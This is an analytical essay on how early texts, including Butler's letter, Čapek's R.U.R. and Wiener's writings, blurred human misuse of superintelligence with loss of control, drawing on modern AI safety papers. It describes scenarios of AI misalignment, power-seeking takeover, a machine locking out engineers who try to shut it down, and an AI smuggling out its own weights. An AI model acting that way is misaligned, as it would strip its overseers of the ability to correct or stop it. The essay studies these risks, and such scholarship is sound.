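# How early writing on superintelligence blurred human misuse and loss of machine control

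## Two dangers from superintelligence and how to tell them apart

Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People who write about it have feared both that humans will use such a machine to do harm and that nobody will be able to control it. The first fear assumes that the machine obeys its user, such as a tyrant trying to conquer the world, while the second assumes that it disobeys its makers. Yet the two fears appear together in plays, novels, popular science and academic papers from the 1920s onward. Some of these writers may have confused them, and others may have had good reasons for joining them. Distinguishing these cases requires a close reading of each text and terms with fixed meanings.

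### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields. By this definition, a machine would have to outdo the best chemists, generals and diplomats at their own work, as well as the best people in nearly every other field, so a program that beat everyone at chess but could do nothing else would not qualify.

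*Human misuse* is harm that happens because a person or group directs a machine towards a harmful end and the machine serves that end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. The paper defines misuse more narrowly, as harm that a user orders against the developer's intent. That suits a company guarding its product against its customers, but it leaves out harm ordered by the developer or by a government that owns the machine. The broader definition includes both, so it also covers *concentration of power*, in which a small group gains lasting dominance through machines that obey it. It doesn't require malice, since a ruler who sincerely believes in a ruinous cause can also misuse a machine.

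*Loss of control* is harm that happens because a machine acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, a machine that runs a power grid might lock out the engineers who try to shut it down and carry on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The word "anyone's" matters because a stolen machine that obeys the thief is still under someone's control. Its owner has lost control of it in the everyday sense, but what follows is human misuse.

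*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a machine pursues and what its makers intended. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. Such a mismatch can arise because the stated goal was a poor stand-in for the real one, or because the machine learned the wrong goal from its training. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed for the old spot.

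Misalignment is one cause of loss of control, but either can occur without the other. If someone notices the stolen cinema seats in time and cancels the booking, the machine was misaligned but remained under control. Humans can also lose control to a machine that is doing what its maker intended. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that humans should have less of it.

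### Three questions for any text

A reader can tell the two dangers apart by asking whose purpose the machine is serving when the harm occurs. If it is a person's, the text describes human misuse. If it is nobody's, or only the machine's, the text describes misalignment and perhaps loss of control. Modern researchers use much the same test. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts most of its risks by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions well. A machine that carries out an order to the letter, with results that the person who gave it would have hated, is harder to classify. It belongs with misalignment because the machine defeats the purpose of the order.

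Asking whether the person in charge could have stopped the machine distinguishes a machine that does something unwelcome from one that its owner can no longer control. It also identifies people who blame their machines to avoid responsibility. If a commander watches a machine commit an atrocity that it devised by itself, could stop it with a word, and stays silent because the atrocity is useful, the commander has misused the machine.

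An author's proposed remedy can help show which danger they have in mind, because authors are often clearer about what they want done than about the danger. Calls for treaties, elections or wiser rulers suggest a worry about human misuse, while calls for off switches or more care in setting a machine's goals suggest a worry about losing control of the machine. This evidence is indirect, since a writer may have favoured the remedy long before thinking about machines. But when the description of the danger is unclear, the remedy may be the best evidence available.

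### A general orders a machine to win a war

Writers can blend the two dangers in three ways, and a single invented story, told three times, shows how they differ.

Human misuse and loss of control are *joined by cause* when one leads to the other. For example, a general who wants to conquer a neighbouring country removes a machine's safety checks because they slow the attack. The machine destroys the neighbour's army, and the general orders a ceasefire. The machine is still pursuing victory and no longer has the checks that would have made it accept the order, so it fights on. Loss of control can also lead to misuse. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of its developer's computers. Telling such a story does not confuse the two dangers. Both are present, and in the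 general's story a reader can identify the refused ceasefire as the moment when one turned into the other.

In the second telling, a newspaper columnist hears about the general's machine and writes only that so terrible a weapon must stay under human control. The columnist may mean that somebody must be able to switch it off, or that the public, rather than one officer, should decide what it does. A machine that obeys the general perfectly meets the first requirement but not the second. Here the dangers are *joined by wording*, since the phrase covers both and leaves unclear which one the columnist means. Of the three blends, only this one is a blur in the strict sense, and even then the surrounding pages may clear it up.

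The third version of the story is about the general's advisers. One proposes giving the machine to an international council, which the adviser expects to start no wars and to notice if the machine misbehaves. Another has heard that the enemy is building a machine too, and urges the general to switch on their own tonight, although its engineers cannot promise to be able to stop it. Both advisers leave the dangers *joined by remedy*. The first offers one solution for both, and the second treats the enemy's misuse as a reason to risk losing control.

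A reader can test a remedy such as a council by considering each danger separately. A council would restrain an ambitious general, but it would have no effect on a machine that ignored it, unless the council could also halt the machine in a way the machine could not prevent.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Safeguards against malicious users do not stop a machine from pursuing something that none of its users want. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues propose training a model to refuse harmful requests, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights from theft. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case the training fails, security measures that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Some tools, such as monitoring, appear on both lists. Monitoring for misuse looks for users' attempts to get at dangerous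 capabilities, while monitoring for misalignment looks at the machine's own conduct.

Perfect obedience in a machine makes a bad user more dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents the problem as a dilemma about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as AI that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. That is close to superintelligence. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence, and people who might interfere are an obstacle to almost any goal. If an AGI's goals differed from its designers' and it was strong enough to push humanity aside, it would therefore have a reason to do so. If its goals instead match those of the people who direct it, those people hold more power than any existing technology could give them, and the machine will pursue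 their thoughtless or malicious goals as ably as it would pursue good ones. A dictator, for example, could rule through such machines only if they obeyed.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond at length to two objections to the claim about takeover. The first is that a moderate amount of power might serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, and be easier to get. They reply that seizing power would take a vastly superior machine little effort, and that more power always helps achieve a goal without limits in time or space. The second objection is that a trained machine may run on a bundle of competing habits and have no single goal to maximise. They answer that such a machine could still learn to plan, and that a machine that plans can notice that power is useful. These replies show that takeover is a serious possibility but not that it is likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say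 that establishing the argument would take extensive empirical evidence.

They also don't think that reducing one danger necessarily increases the other. In principle, they argue, some ways of aligning a machine need not help bad users. For example, a machine could refuse to fight a war of conquest, whoever gave the order, and still let its operators switch it off. In practice, they judge that many current alignment techniques plausibly do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They add that misuse requires only a certain degree of alignment, which depends on the circumstances. A machine that follows most orders may be obedient enough for a tyrant to use and still escape the tyrant's control later, so a story in which one danger leads to the other can be coherent.

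### Reading old texts with new categories

Formal categories for AI risk date only from about 2016, so a reader who applies them to a play from 1920 can easily fault the playwright for missing a distinction that playwrights weren't expected to make. Existing histories of the subject have a related weakness, since they mostly look for precursors of current ideas.

Accounts of early thinking about AI risk mostly list the same people and works. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline that runs from the English writer Samuel Butler in 1863 to the novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, and includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the novel *Colossus*. pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, a community wiki article based on Muehlhauser's work, adds Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Critch and Russell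 name Butler, Čapek, Turing, Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Bengio and colleagues cite Turing, Good and Wiener specifically for raising concerns about loss of control. Everyone on the list is usually read as a forerunner of the *control problem*, the problem of getting a machine to do what its makers want when it is more capable than they are.

Muehlhauser was looking for the first appearance of each idea, so it made sense to give old texts new labels. He classifies a 1947 novelette by Jack Williamson as a case of "perverse instantiation" and a 1977 novel about a computer worm as containing a "treacherous turn". Both phrases come from a book by Bostrom that had not yet come out when Muehlhauser wrote. Labeling texts this way leaves out whatever doesn't fit the label. His entry for *R.U.R.* notes that robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, but doesn't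 mention what humans had been using the robots for.

The modern distinction between misuse and loss of control fits Butler's work badly. In the 1863 letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler suggested that people were creating their own successors. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) place the letter in a long line of writing about machines that reproduce and evolve. They think current debates neglect this writing because those debates seldom look back beyond the 1940s. They say Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as the machines needed people to feed and repair them. Butler's later novel *Erewhon* (1872) described people breeding better and better machines because they believed it was in their interest.

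In Butler's account, the machines improve because countless people each pursue an ordinary advantage, and none of them means any harm. No one in charge could have stopped the process, and no machine refuses an order. The remedy in the 1863 letter is to destroy every machine of every sort. Judged by the three questions, Butler's fear comes closer to what researchers now call *structural risk*, harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions with no single ill-meaning person or faulty machine to blame. It was neither human misuse nor loss of control as defined above, although Butler heads nearly every list of people who saw the control problem coming.

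In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into matching pairs. One pair sets the hope that AI will give its owners power over other people, which they call dominance, against the fear that AI will turn on us, which they call uprising. Everyone but the owner would see this dominance as misuse, so the pair matches a hope for one of the two dangers with a fear of the other. It also suggests why a careful author might have written about both at once. If the people most eager to build an all-powerful servant are those who want to rule with it, then their ambition leads to the rebellion, and a story about the rebellion would have to include that ambition to explain how it began.

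## Čapek's R.U.R.: robots misused as soldiers who then revolt

### Butler's machines need no villain

In Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius, machines take over the world without disobeying anyone. People keep and improve the machines that are useful to them, and this selection shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. Each improvement commits more people to feeding, repairing and building machines. Butler predicts that humans will become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that they will probably be better off for it. He imagines the machines without greed or ambition, so they intend no more harm than the people do.

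The letter also contains a test for whether humans have already lost control. Butler urges his readers to destroy every machine, then imagines someone objecting that this is impossible. If so, he answers, human servitude has already begun, because people have made something they cannot destroy. This resembles asking whether the person in charge could have stopped the machine, but Butler asks it about the whole human race. The obstacle is people's need for their machines, which put up no resistance.

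It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant all this. In the letter, he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" with no sign that he is joking. He rewrote the letter more than once before it became part of the machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. In a preface to the novel, he complained that some reviewers had taken those chapters for an attack on Darwin. He denied mocking Darwin but didn't say whether he feared machines. Later readers, including Norbert Wiener, used him as a source of serious warnings.

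### The play, act by act

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in January 1921, also shows people coming to depend on their machines, but it adds shareholders, armies and a massacre. John Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* describes Čapek, who had just lived through the First World War, as appalled by its mechanical and chemical weapons. Many English-speaking readers know the play from Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). It treats the Czech original rather freely, according to the literary journal Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022), so its order of events is more reliable evidence than its exact wording.

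The first act takes place on a remote island, at a factory that makes robots from artificial flesh. The robots can pass for human. Old Rossum, who discovered the process, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted cheap workers, and left out everything a worker could do without, such as the ability to feel happy. In fifteen years the price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $150, and one robot replaces two and a half workmen. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years goods will cost almost nothing and nobody will have to work.

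Helena Glory visits to liberate the robots, but she sees no sign that they want liberty. When Domin offers to have his robot typist dissected, the typist shows no fear. But occasionally a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. Helena thinks this is the robot's soul, while the managers call it "Robot's Cramp", treat it as a mechanical fault and send the robot to be crushed in the stamping mill.

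By the second act, ten years later, Helena has married Domin. She recalls that American workmen rose up against the robots and smashed them, and that people gave the robots guns to use against the workmen. Governments then turned robots into soldiers, and many wars followed. Domin calls these "passing troubles". Week-old newspapers report that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, and that robot infantry in Madrid have fired on a crowd, killing and wounding nine thousand. When her old servant asks why the company keeps selling robots as soldiers, Helena replies that Domin can't know what buyers will use them for and must fill the orders he receives.

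Women have also stopped having children. Dr. Gall, the company's chief physiologist, says people have become superfluous because so many robots are at work. Universities have petitioned for limits on production, though nobody dares to propose stopping it altogether. The shareholders refuse to limit it, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them "like mad".

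The same newspapers report that robots at Le Havre have founded an organisation of their own. On the island, Radius, a robot with an exceptionally good brain, smashes statues and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people". Under a strict rule, any robot that has such an attack must go to the stamping mill, but Helena gets Radius spared. She then burns both copies of old Rossum's formula, hoping to put an end to the factory.

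Helena doesn't know that the managers were counting on the formula for making robots to save them. Robots cannot reproduce, so if the revolt reached the island, the managers planned to sail away with the formula and wait for the robots to surrender. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they conclude that the revolt has failed, and Domin announces his next product, "National Robots". Factories in every country will make robots of different colours and languages, and the company will encourage them to hate one another so that they never unite against humans. Then the managers hear from the harbour that the boat has brought only leaflets, in which the rebel robots order robots everywhere to kill all humans, save the factories and go back to work.

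In the third act, robots surround the house. The managers agree to trade the formula for their lives, but Helena confesses that she has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands. In the epilogue, a year later, Alquist is the last human alive. Without the formula, the robots will die out within twenty years. They offer him the earth in return for it, but he cannot reconstruct it. The play ends with two robots who are each willing to die for the other, and Alquist calls them Adam and Eve.

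### How the wars lead to the revolt

The robots' violence serves human purposes at the start of the story, but only their own by the end. In Madrid, robot soldiers shoot into a crowd to put down a rebellion for a government, which is human misuse. The robots' later leaflets, which call for killing all humans, serve no human purpose, and by then nobody can call the robots off, which is loss of control.

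The massacre of the 700,000 is harder to classify, because the soldiers may have been still obeying orders or already revolting. Helena says that they acted "evidently at the order of their commander", but "evidently" shows that she is guessing, and the newspaper report doesn't mention an order. Robots were already organising when the report was printed. The leaflets tell all robots to spare no man and no woman, as the soldiers were already doing.

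Everyone with some power to prevent the disaster points to someone else. Domin fills orders, and Busman, the business manager, says that demand controls output, not management. Once the revolt begins, the humans' only remaining leverage is the formula for making robots, which might have worked, judging by what the robots later offer for it. But Helena had burned it because children had stopped being born. In trying to save humanity from dying out, she removed its last protection against the robots.

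The characters' remedies also differ in which dangers they address. Domin's National Robots might prevent a worldwide revolt, but only by making robots eager to fight foreigners, which would suit any government planning a war. Closing the factory, as Helena begs Domin to do, would have prevented both misuse and revolt if he had done it early enough.

In *R.U.R.*, human misuse therefore helps cause the loss of control, though it explains the robots' means of revolt better than their motive. Besieged in the house, Gall calls it criminal of Europe to have taught the robots to fight. Fabry, the chief engineer, notes that the robots now aiming a gunboat at them are practised marksmen. Orders from armies and manufacturers also explain why robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

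The play offers several explanations of why the robots want to revolt. Gall confesses that three years earlier he secretly changed the robots' "irritability", making them more like human beings. Helena had asked him to, hoping that more human robots would hate people less. Neither of them wanted to harm anyone, and the change had the opposite of its intended effect, so this looks more like misalignment than misuse. Busman objects that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, and blames the number of robots instead. But a few hundred could be enough to lead the others, as the synopsis printed with the English version suggests. Radius gives another reason in the epilogue, telling Alquist that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings" and that he should read history. If Radius is right, the wars gave the robots the desire to dominate as well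 as the skills to do it.

Gall's few hundred rebels would have had no trained army to lead without the wars. It is less clear what would have happened without Gall's experiment, since robots were already having their "cramps" ten years earlier. The characters never settle who is to blame. A reader can still tell the misuse from the revolt, and the only real uncertainty is which of the two the massacre belongs to.

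These robots are also not superintelligent. They have excellent memories and claim in their leaflets to be more intelligent than man, but in the epilogue they can do only what humans show them and cannot work out how their own bodies were made. They win because they are numerous and have guns. Human customers gave them both advantages, so human misuse matters more in *R.U.R.* than it would in a story about a machine that could outwit everyone unaided.

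### Dominance and uprising

The pair of dominance and uprising is one of four in Cave and Dihal's survey, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which treats control as the link between each hope and its fear:

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives ("immortality") | Losing one's identity ("inhumanity") |
| A life free of work ("ease") | Becoming redundant ("obsolescence") |
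| Having one's desires fulfilled ("gratification") | Humans becoming redundant to each other ("alienation") |
| Power over others ("dominance") | AI turning against us ("uprising") |

The last pair, the hope for dominance and the fear of an uprising, fits *R.U.R.*, where governments buy robots to gain power over their enemies and their own citizens. In the play, the hope leads to the uprising because the robot armies carry it out, though pairing a hope with a fear doesn't in itself show that one causes the other.

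The play also contains the second pair. Domin wants to free people from work, but once freed, they stop having children. As Jordan points out, this dooms humanity even before Radius leads the revolt. People would have died out even if every robot had kept obeying, though nobody intended it. This resembles the danger Butler described, except that Butler expected the machines to keep their humans alive and comfortable.

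Cave and Dihal argue that imagined accounts of AI can affect how people develop, use and regulate it, even when those accounts have little to do with the real technology. If they are right, remembering the robot soldiers in Madrid as well as the revolt in *R.U.R.* would lead people to want restraints on governments and not only on robots.

### Robots as exploited workers

Some critics think that *R.U.R.* is mainly about the treatment of workers. On this reading, what the owners call "loss of control" the robots would call liberation. In *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter of *AI Narratives*, Kanta Dihal sets the play against the long history of slave revolts and argues that intelligent machines might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. A review of the book in Resenha Crítica quotes the chapter's conclusion that the uprising story "is not about the technology itself".

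"Robot" comes from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs, and *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* (Engelsberg Ideas) connects the choice of word with Czech memories of feudal servitude. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots, Domin corrects her, saying that robots are bought and sold. He later admits that he wanted to make mankind an aristocracy living off "millions of mechanical slaves". The robots' leaflets call man a parasite, and the one man they spare is a manual worker.

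The human workers complicate this reading. In the play, armed robots first face workmen who have revolted against them, so the robots begin as a weapon against labour. Radius also wants to rule over people rather than be their equal, and his followers kill workers along with shareholders.

The robots' grievance also varies with the translation. In the English text that Jordan quotes, Radius declares after the victory that "Mankind gave us too little life" and that the robots wanted more, which sounds like an oppressed class explaining itself. In Selver and Playfair's version of the scene, he only proclaims the rule of the robots. Čapek's comments are inconclusive. Jordan quotes him telling the London *Saturday Review* that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands", which suggests that he had loss of control in mind. But he also told his critics that he was "much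 more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

Even if the robots' cause is just, the revolt still counts as loss of control, because the term applies whether or not the people responsible for a machine deserve to be obeyed. The workers' reading does change the account of misuse, which is usually defined as harm that people do to others with a machine. If Gall's altered robots can feel fear and pain, as Radius seems to when Gall pricks his hand and threatens him with the stamping mill, then their owners are also harming the robots.

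## Norbert Wiener, 1950 to 1964: from rulers using machines to machines misreading orders

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, whose central idea is feedback: a system registers the results of its actions and uses them to correct what it does next. Wiener came to fear machines that have no desires and simply carry out a badly worded order, unlike Čapek's robots, which revolt partly because they have come to want power. At first, though, he worried more about the people who would own the machines.

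### A machine for governing

Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in October 1948. That December, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with an interest in logic, reviewed it in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first reactions to the book in the general press and notes that hardly any true computers existed when Dubarle wrote it.

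Dubarle's article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with devices that already existed or seemed feasible, such as anti-aircraft predictors and chess-playing machines. Dubarle then supposes that a machine could gather figures on production and markets, combine them with average human psychology, and predict what would most likely happen next. A state might use such machines for all its political decisions.

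Dubarle used game theory, the mathematics of how players choose strategies against one another, to explain what the state would gain. If government is a game with many players, a state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one able to coordinate the whole. Everyone else would have to cooperate with the plan or face ruin. The state wouldn't need violence to win because it would play better than everyone else.

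Dubarle doubted that this would happen soon, because people react to events and their reactions change the rules of the game while the machine is still making its predictions. He cited the opinion polls that had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election as president. As far as he could tell, the predictions could become stable only if skilled players exploited a public that didn't understand what was going on, or if the public willingly left its decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that made the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice. By 1950, as Triclot recounts, Dubarle was writing that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

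The name "governing machine" could mean a machine that rules or one that helps people rule. Wiener settled the question in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book first published in 1950. Replying to Dubarle, he wrote that there was no danger of the machine taking control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude to have purposes of its own as people do. He thought the real danger was that such machines "may be used by a human being or a block of human beings" to gain more control over everyone else.

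Wiener feared that people would use machines to concentrate power. He clearly distinguished this misuse from loss of control and considered it the greater danger. He added that political leaders might not even need machines, since they could govern by techniques as indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing this through groups of policymakers who applied game theory mechanically.

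Wiener had held this view for some time. In a passage of *Cybernetics* written in 1947, he saw only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society might outweigh what the new science was contributing to the concentration of power. Steve Heims quotes the passage in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Heims finds the 1950 edition of that book blunter and more political than its successor. In it, Wiener protested against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return.

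In his reply to Dubarle, Wiener says that the machine's great weakness has saved people "so far" from being dominated by it, and that it cannot "yet" take account of how varied and uncertain human affairs are. He was describing the computers of the early 1950s, and his wording leaves open the possibility that better ones could dominate people.

### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

In the same chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener raises a different worry, which doesn't depend on anyone trying to dominate others. It first appears in his discussion of chess. Claude Shannon, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that could evaluate military situations, and Wiener took the suggestion seriously. He distinguishes between *constraints*, which fix part of a machine's behaviour permanently, and *preferences*,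 which only make some behaviour more likely. He warns that if designers let a chess machine learn without building in the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else altogether.

Wiener then complains that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", by which he means the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He tells of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but turned out to care only about its mechanism. Wiener thinks people like that will accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles lie behind them. They will end up like the father in W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", who wishes for money on a magic talisman and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

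Wiener likens a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it takes its instructions literally. He compares one that can learn to the djinnee, or genie, that a fisherman releases from a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*. Such a machine need not make the decisions its owners would have made, or even decisions they could accept. Both comparisons describe what researchers now call misalignment. Wiener doesn't say how this danger compares with that of a ruler who owns a governing machine, though he discusses the two within a few pages of each other.

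At the end of the chapter, Wiener extends the word "machine" to bureaucracies, laboratories, armies and corporations, which use people as "cogs and levers and rods". A monkey's paw of skin and bone, he writes, is as deadly as one made of steel. The comparison is good, since an organisation can also pursue a target that nobody inside it would defend. But a corporation may do harm because its directors want it to, because nobody can restrain it, or because its competitors would ruin it if it behaved better. These causes call for different remedies, and Wiener's broad use of "machine" covers them all. In the terms used for the general's story, he has joined by wording the dangers he separated a few pages earlier.

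### The 1960 paper, step by step

Wiener gave the lecture *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. He opens by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. People who held this belief concluded that a machine must always remain open to human correction, and so they dismissed Samuel Butler's old prediction that machines would come to dominate people.

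Wiener's first argument against this belief concerns speed. He grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine can finish its task before they understand it, and then criticism comes too late. Similarly, a driver can see a wall and know how to brake, yet hit the wall before reacting. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators, so the argument applies to machines far short of superintelligence.

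He next considers machines that learn, using the example of an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces it has and how freely they can move, then chooses the legal move with the best total. Its weights never change, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use that trick forever. A learning program also reviews past games from time to time and changes the weights to favour whatever tended to occur in winning games. In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener says such a program might compare weightings of 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces.

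After ten to twenty hours of play and training, a learning program could beat the person who had programmed it at checkers. Wiener concludes that such programs escape from their makers' "completely effective control". He uses "control" loosely, because a losing programmer could no longer predict the program's moves but could still switch off the computer. Unpredictability becomes dangerous only when combined with the machine's speed, because people can't prepare for a move they didn't foresee or stop one that is already over.

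Wiener's third example is nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn this from real wars, because enough nuclear wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to define winning. If that definition differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win the war as defined but sacrifice everything the country cared about, including the country's survival.

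The state in this example has built a machine for killing people. If it started a war of conquest, the deaths on the other side would result from human misuse. But Wiener discusses only the destruction of the country that owns the machine. That outcome serves nobody's purpose, so it is misalignment, and it becomes loss of control if the machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it. The state with the machine is therefore the victim in this example, whereas it was the threat in Wiener's reply to Dubarle.

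Wiener then compares the problem to slavery, which he calls self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want slaves to be intelligent enough to help them and also to obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. As machines operate at a higher level, he says, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer.

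This is the weakest step in the paper. The Roman example is a guess, and a Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, while the war machine has only the goal its programmers gave it. Wiener also doesn't mention that if great intelligence ruled out obedience, machines would become harder for a tyrant to misuse as they improved.

Wiener then returns to feedback. To prevent a disaster, people must be able to stop the machine and know that something is going wrong. He compares people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand up because they get no information about the position of their limbs. He also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production, but the factory may bankrupt him with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should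 have stopped it six months earlier.

In the paper's best-known sentence, Wiener says that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started need to check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The inability to interfere matters because a wrong purpose does limited damage in a machine that people can watch and correct. Wiener describes misalignment and the inability to intervene as separate problems, and he expects their combination to be disastrous.

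The "we" in that sentence doesn't specify who would give the orders, which was the question Wiener had put first in 1954. The 1960 paper puts loss of control first, and its remedy does nothing about misuse. A dictator could follow Wiener's advice exactly and become more dangerous as a result.

### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, disagreed with the conclusions Wiener drew from it. "A machine is not a genie", he replied in *Science* in September 1960, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism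 isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report from that year. According to its headline, IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over.

Samuel's reply works well against some of Wiener's comparisons. The Greek slave has a will, and so does the genie, who has vowed to kill the fisherman. In 1954, Wiener had used the genie to illustrate machines that learn and the monkey's paw to illustrate machines that take orders literally. By 1960, he listed both as examples of magic that carries out orders literally, although the genie's threat did not come from a badly worded order. A reader could easily conclude that Wiener believed in hostile machines.

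The bottle factory is much harder to answer this way, because everything it does comes from its instructions. The trouble could start with what Samuel himself called "subsidiary intentions". A programmer who tells a machine to win a war game, but forgets to say that the country must survive, has also told it to sacrifice the country whenever that helps it win. The machine would follow the programmer's rules perfectly while doing something the programmer would hate.

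The *International AI Safety Report* describes an agent that kept heading for the place where its coin used to be. No part of it had broken, and its trainers had wanted it to fetch the coin. Its error therefore came from neither a breakdown nor its trainers' intentions, which would be the only sources of harm from a machine if Samuel were right.

Wiener returned to the point in *God and Golem, Inc.* He accepts that, in one sense, Samuel had built all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it. But if Samuel had foreseen every habit the program would acquire, he should have beaten it easily, and for a considerable period he usually lost. Wiener adds that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. This harmless episode supports Wiener's claim that a designer may not foresee what a learning machine will do, but it is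 little evidence of whether anyone could stop such a machine.

Samuel still disagreed with Wiener in 1981, when he commented on one of Wiener's older papers for Pesi Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. He admitted in a letter to Masani that it had been very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. In the comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. That judgment was reasonable for the computers of 1981, but it doesn't answer an argument about what faster machines with more responsibility might do.

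### People who hide behind machines

Wiener returns to human misuse in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book about cybernetics and religion. He says that using the "magic" of automation for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war is a sin, and proposes to call it simony or sorcery. Simony is the buying and selling of Church offices and sacred powers. He means that some people take a great power that ought to serve everyone and use it for themselves.

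The person most likely to commit this sin is the "gadget worshiper", a powerful man who is impatient with human unreliability and surrounds himself with meek subordinates. Machines delight him because they are fast and never talk back, and Wiener mentions the robots of *R.U.R.* as such servants. If the man's plans are morally doubtful, a mechanical servant will not even give him a questioning glance. Wiener had worried in 1960 that intelligent machines would not obey, but he now worries that obedient machines will free their owners from needing other people's cooperation, which had been a check on their power.

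Wiener thinks gadget worshipers also want to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions by leaving them to something else, though this motive is harder to prove in any particular case. His examples are shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, firing squads in which some of the rifles hold blanks, and the defence of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official tried in Jerusalem in 1961. He is certain that the official who pushes the button in the next and last atomic war will ease his conscience in the same way.

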